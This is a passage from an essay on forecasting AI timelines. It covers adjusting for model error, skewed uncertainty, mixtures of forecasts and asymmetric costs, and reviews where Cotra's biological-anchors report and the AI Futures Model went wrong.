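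But the 4% came from a model that its authors had good reason to doubt. One of their November methods kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027 for AI that could replace all human researchers. This method treats the model as correct and the real world as one of its rare cases. The authors also looked for flaws in the model but reached no firm conclusions. A simpler method, which extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, gave dates between July and September 2027.

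The largest part of the December 2025 delay came from the forecasters lowering the expected effect of AI on research before full automation. Eleven months later, that effect surprised them. If METR is right, they had fixed real mistakes in the old model but ended up with an estimate that was too low. The November revision could similarly overshoot in the other direction, because it rests on one difficult measurement.

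Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). A forecaster might therefore change their forecast dates too much after each mildly impressive model, and too little when the trend has broken.

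How much a surprise should change a forecast also depends on which belief was wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that misses on that year's benchmarks should not much change the views of forecasters as a group. Some people expect AGI late because they think scores will rise slowly, so a high score gives them a reason to expect it sooner. Others expect scores to rise quickly but think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI, so the same score gives them little reason to change their date.

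Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people overreacted in November by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. But he also thinks that many of the revisions were months overdue, and asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company had already reported about its pace. Those who expected roughly what METR found had no reason to wait for the report before revising their forecasts. Likewise, anyone who now accepts that progress has doubled in speed should expect another report with the same finding to change their forecasts very little.

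## Putting lopsided uncertainty into a forecast

A forecaster who has corrected for past misses still has to allow for surprises that those misses don't indicate. The forecaster can widen the forecast, shift it, or skew it by stretching one tail more than the other. Each of these changes requires a different kind of evidence.

| Change | What would justify it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Past results often fell outside the intervals on both sides, or the model holds an uncertain quantity fixed | A growth rate entered as a single number |
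| Shift | Misses that repeat on one side, or an omission that affects almost every scenario | The time it takes to make a system reliable |
| Skew | An event that probably won't happen but would move the date a long way in one direction | A ban on large training runs, or a much cheaper training method |

Shah cited the work of making systems reliable and a possible public backlash as reasons for moving Cotra's median later. By this division, only the reliability work justified a shift, because almost every route to a useful product includes it. A backlash might never come, so it belonged in the late tail of the forecast.

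### The chance that the model is wrong

Most forecasting models leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for adding it. For any event *X*,

P(*X*) = P(*X* given model right) · P(model right) + P(*X* given model wrong) · P(model wrong)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

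A one-in-a-thousand chance of error hardly matters for ordinary probabilities. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. But a model of AI timelines is far more likely than that to contain an error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The model behind *AI 2027* had a bug and a missing factor that together changed its answer by about two years.

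"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, model and calculations to estimate the chance of error. In AI forecasting, the theory might be that capability depends on computing power and the efficiency of methods. The model then specifies how fast each will grow, and the code carries out the calculations. If a forecaster is 90% sure of the theory, 80% sure of the model given the theory, and 95% sure of the code, the chance that all three are right is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68%.

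Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about a model could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Their argument applies to very small probabilities, which doubt raises because almost any replacement for one in a billion is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers probabilities close to 100%.

### Surprises in an eight-year forecast

Suppose a model gives a median of eight years until some capability arrives. The waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the probability falls between 5 and 13 years. Now suppose the model could be wrong in two ways. A fast surprise would shorten the median to three years, and a slow one would lengthen it to 25, with the same spread on the logarithmic scale.

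After a fast surprise, the capability has an 85% chance of arriving within five years. After a slow one, the chance is less than 0.1%. With a 15% weight on each surprise, the overall chance is

0.70 × 17% + 0.15 × 85% + 0.15 × 0.1% ≈ 25%

The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Weight on surprises | Median | Mean | Within 5 years | Beyond 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 years | 9.1 years | 17% | 10% |
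| 15% fast, 15% slow | 8.0 years | 11.1 years | 25% | 20% |
| 20% fast, 10% slow | 7.4 years | 9.9 years | 29% | 16% |
| 10% fast, 20% slow | 8.7 years | 12.4 years | 21% | 24% |

Equal weights leave the median at eight years but raise the chance of an early arrival by almost half. Even when slow surprises are twice as likely as fast ones, an early arrival is more likely than under the model alone. Slow surprises would have to be about four times as likely as fast ones for the chance to fall below 17%. So even if surprises usually cause delays, accounting for them can raise the forecast chance of arrival within the next five years.

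The median and the mean can also move in opposite directions. With 20% probability on fast surprises and 10% on slow ones, the median is about seven months earlier than in the original model, but the mean is more than nine months later because a slow surprise adds so many years.

The assumed size of a surprise matters as much as its weight. If a fast surprise brought the median down to five years instead of three, equal weights would give only a 20% chance of arrival within five years. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how often similar forecasts have missed by a factor of two and by a factor of three.

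### Past errors and two-piece curves

A forecaster can build the interval directly from past errors. In the five benchmark results from the AI Digest survey of early 2025, the ratio of the actual gain over the year to the median respondent's expected gain was 0.56 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.04 for FrontierMath, 1.06 for RE-Bench, 1.35 for OSWorld and 1.74 for Cybench.

These five numbers divide the possible values into six ranges, including the ones below the lowest number and above the highest. If the next result is equally likely to fall in any of the six, it has a four-in-six chance of landing between the lowest number, 0.56, and the highest, 1.74. A forecast gain of 20 points then gets a 67% interval from 11 to 35 points. The interval's lopsidedness comes from the data rather than from a forecaster's choice. But all five results come from the same year, so the method could badly underestimate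 how much results vary from year to year.

A forecaster who wants to choose the skew can use a two-piece normal distribution, which joins halves of two different bell curves at the most likely value, *m*. The height of the curve at *x* is

*k* · exp(−(*x* − *m*)²/2*σ*₁²) before *m*, and *k* · exp(−(*x* − *m*)²/2*σ*₂²) after it

where *k* = √(2/π)/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂) makes the total probability one. The share of the probability before *m* is *σ*₁/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂). The Bank of England used this distribution for the fan charts of inflation that it introduced in 1996. Its policymakers chose a most likely path, a width guided by past forecast errors, and a skew that expressed whether they thought inflation more likely to come in above that path or below it.

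The two-piece curve suits inflation two years ahead better than it suits AI timelines. Kokotajlo's forecast in Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and had a median of 2030. A two-piece curve with those features has its 90th percentile in about 2035, while Kokotajlo's was after 2050. Each half of the curve has the thin tail of a bell curve, so a mixture like the one in the eight-year example is better for a forecast that peaks within a few years but leaves a serious chance of waiting several decades.

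Mixing also works for combining forecasts that disagree. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mentions an alternative that weights each forecast by its precision. Suppose one forecaster expects AI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. Precision weighting gives a bell curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, and a 2% chance of arrival before 2033. An equal mixture gives 36%. Precision weighting is correct for two independent measurements of the same length, where errors tend to cancel. But if two forecasters have incompatible theories, one of them is probably wrong, and it makes no sense to be surer of 2040 than either forecaster is of their own date.

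### When one kind of error costs more

People sometimes give early dates because a late warning would be worse than a false alarm. In 1969 the econometrician Clive Granger analysed how to choose a forecast when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. The best number to act on then generally differs from the mean or the median, even though the probabilities have not changed.

Suppose a government is deciding when to have safeguards ready. Each year that they come too late costs four units, and each year that they stand ready before AI arrives costs one. Postponing them slightly adds to the cost at a rate of four if AI has already arrived by that date, and saves at a rate of one if it hasn't. The two balance when

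4 · P(arrived) = 1 · P(not arrived)

so the government should aim for the date by which AI has a 20% chance of having arrived. In the eight-year model, that is 5.3 years away. With a 15% weight on each kind of surprise, it is 4.4 years away. The median is eight years in both cases, and anyone who asks for the government's forecast should hear eight.

Keeping the two numbers apart prevents people from making the same adjustment twice. If forecasters move their medians earlier to be safe, and the government then plans for the 20th percentile of what they publish, it will spend money on safeguards much sooner than the costs justify. Someone who loses more by acting too early than too late, such as a pension fund, couldn't use the published forecast.

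### What went wrong with biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report is the best case for studying adjustments, because she explained hers and later data show which of them helped. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. A 2022 Epoch AI explainer describes the biological comparisons, or anchors, behind the first estimate. The lowest anchor puts the requirement at about 10²⁸ operations, starting from the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹, counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

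Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of them were much too low. This applies the rule for model error but allows only for a surprise that delays arrival. If that 10% adds nothing to the chance of arrival by 2050, leaving it out would have raised the chance from 47% to 52%.

She also thought the model overstated the chance of an early arrival, because of bottlenecks nobody had foreseen, and understated the chance of arrival by later dates, because researchers would probably find other routes by then. Both corrections are reasonable, but together they would narrow the forecast by moving probability toward the middle, even though both came from thinking about what the model had left out.

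Shah shared the feeling that some problem would come up. He recalled in 2022 that Cotra had allowed for this partly by giving more weight to the anchors that required the most computation. Shah preferred to move the model's output later for a stated reason, the difficulty of deployment. His way is easier to check, because readers can see the size of the adjustment and remove it if they disagree. By then he had also noticed that the model left out AI speeding up AI research, which was the main reason he had come to think his own dates were too late.

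Neither of them had adjusted the estimate for algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) traces most of the error to that estimate. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make computing power about 30% more effective each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the improvement at about 200%. She had also somewhat underestimated the growth of computing power itself. Together, the two factors multiplied effective computing power by 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had assumed.

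A rough calculation shows how much each correction matters. Suppose effective computing power grows steadily and transformative AI needs a trillion times as much as went into GPT-3, which is about the multiple Alexander has in mind.

| Estimates corrected | Growth per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years |
| Computing power only | 4.7-fold | 17.9 years |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13.1 years |
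| Both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years |

With 2020 as the starting point, the original growth rate gives a forecast in the early 2040s, and the corrected rate gives about 2032. The analyst John Crox put the new figures into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model and got 2030.

Part of the mistake came from Cotra's caution. Her main source had found that the computing power needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers had worked directly on that task and a transformative system might require progress on several separate problems. With the 16-month figure, the calculation in the table would give 18 years instead of 21.6. The rest of the mistake came from the source, because the image task was easy by 2020 standards and later research found much faster gains on hard tasks.

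Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. The anchors covered 13 orders of magnitude, which made the forecast look very uncertain, yet it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. The model needed more uncertainty about algorithmic progress. A distribution for its growth rate would have put more probability on early dates without anyone having to predict which discoveries would produce them.

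One commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave a less forgiving explanation, that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to change something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little choice because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. The commenter answered that other parts of the model did leave room, since Cotra gave about five reasons for moving her median to 2040 in 2022, and none was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but forecasters can reduce the risk by choosing their inputs before they see the resulting date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead tried to do this in August 2026, with one exception they acknowledged. Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before choosing some of his inputs.

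In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. His claim that the method bounds timelines has held up fairly well for the late end of the forecast and badly for the early end.

### Outside adjustments to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project publishes each forecaster's personal view next to its model's output. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of programming. He pushed the median back to mid-2032 and stretched the late tail, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He was allowing for undiscovered mistakes in the model, as he had with the previous one, and for a possible shortage of training data.

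A mistake in a model could make its dates too early or too late, but modellers probably leave out necessary steps more often than they invent unnecessary ones. That supports Lifland's direction, because missing steps make the dates too early. The errors the project has found so far mostly fit. The *AI 2027* model had ignored the growing difficulty of research. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that an approximation in the newer model would have made full automation of programming look too close, and that they had left out the time it takes to retrain a model with new methods. But some of the model's inputs seemed too cautious, which would make its dates too late. In the same update, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions, and Halstead expected more spending on AI than the model's December figures allowed for.

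Lifland adjusted the other way for what happens after programming is automated. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, and he raised it to 60%. He still thought that unknown mistakes pointed toward slower progress, but he gave more weight to a known omission that pointed toward faster progress, the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

Halstead's adjustment in August 2026 can be written as a mixture. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of automated programming by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A forecaster would reach the same numbers by giving the model a 20% chance of being wrong, and then expecting a 20% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035 if it was:

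0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Other combinations would also work, but writing one down gives critics something more specific to dispute than a feeling that 70% is too high.

He used a more detailed method for the time between automated programming and AGI. In a random quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months, in case research contains steps that nobody can speed up. He also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in equal shares of the simulations, and no maximum in the rest, because automated chip production would make a very long wait unlikely. Each surprise therefore changes only one end of the distribution.

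Kokotajlo became more confident in August because three methods agreed, based on time horizons, programmers' speedup and company revenue. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check because a second independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. If three arguments each have a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is under 3%. But Kokotajlo's three methods only estimate how much effective computing power full automation would require. The same model then projects when AI will reach that level. If the projection is wrong, all three dates are wrong, and the chance of that could still be close to 30%.

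### Counting each surprise once

Halstead's notes also show how a forecast might count the same obstacle twice. He thought that poor judgment and misalignment in AI systems might hold back the automation of programming. These faults already make AI less useful to programmers, so the measured trend in programmers' productivity includes their effect. Lowering the forecast further is justified only if the faults will become a bigger obstacle than they have been. Halstead thought they might, if technical skill improved faster than reliability and the work needed both.

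Fast surprises raise the same problem. Time horizons went from doubling about every seven months to about every four after developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. A forecaster who extends the seven-month trend should add some chance of another discovery of that size. One who extends the four-month trend has already assumed that such gains will continue, and should add only the chance of a discovery that speeds up growth even more. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought growth would probably fall back toward the older rate, because reinforcement learning would soon use most of the training compute and could not keep expanding as quickly. That is a reason to add a slow surprise to a forecast that extends the recent trend, but not to one that extends the older trend, which never included the boost from reinforcement learning.

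A model can also account for the same concern in several places. Cotra made modest allowances for unforeseen difficulty in the slower rate of algorithmic progress, in the 10% reserved for requirements above every anchor, and, if Shah remembered correctly, in the weights on the anchors. A forecaster can find such repetition by listing each adjustment next to the event it is meant to cover.

Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown have to be adjusted for the chance of one before anyone uses them to plan. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said that their dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible. If the chance of arrival by 2030 is 60% on that assumption, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2030, the overall chance is 45%. Anyone who compares the 60% with a forecast that already includes regulation has to remove the slowdown from that forecast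 first.

Some people also treat a model's flaws as a reason to ignore it. Astral Codex Ten describes critics who reasoned that, because Cotra's forecast might be wrong, they could keep assuming nothing unusual would happen soon. The forecast was wrong, and transformative AI now looks closer than it did in 2020.

### Planning for early and late dates

Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He thinks people's forecasts should be roughly this broad because well-informed experts disagree so much, and he suggests a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's 2023 views as a reasonable start. In *Broad Timelines* he compares a government that picks the date it likes best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they may not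 agree until AI is already transforming the world.

In the eight-year example, broadening the forecast changes the value of some projects much more than others. A project that needs five years to pay off has an 83% chance of being in time according to the model alone and 75% once each kind of surprise gets a 15% weight, so it loses less than a tenth of its expected value. For a project that pays off only if AI takes more than 15 years, the chance doubles from 10% to 20%. Someone who plans only for the median will undervalue both emergency preparations and very slow work such as founding a field of research.

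A late arrival also changes which projects make sense, because the world will be different by then. Ord thinks that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the industry, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans that depend on the current American government or leading laboratories therefore mostly suit an early arrival. So do public warnings that would discredit the people who gave them if nothing dramatic happened by 2030.

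Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting a late arrival. Fewer people work on safety now than probably will later, which favors doing some of that work immediately. But he guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times as valuable as the next best. One person usually has to commit to a single project, but a funder can support work that prepares for both early and late arrival.
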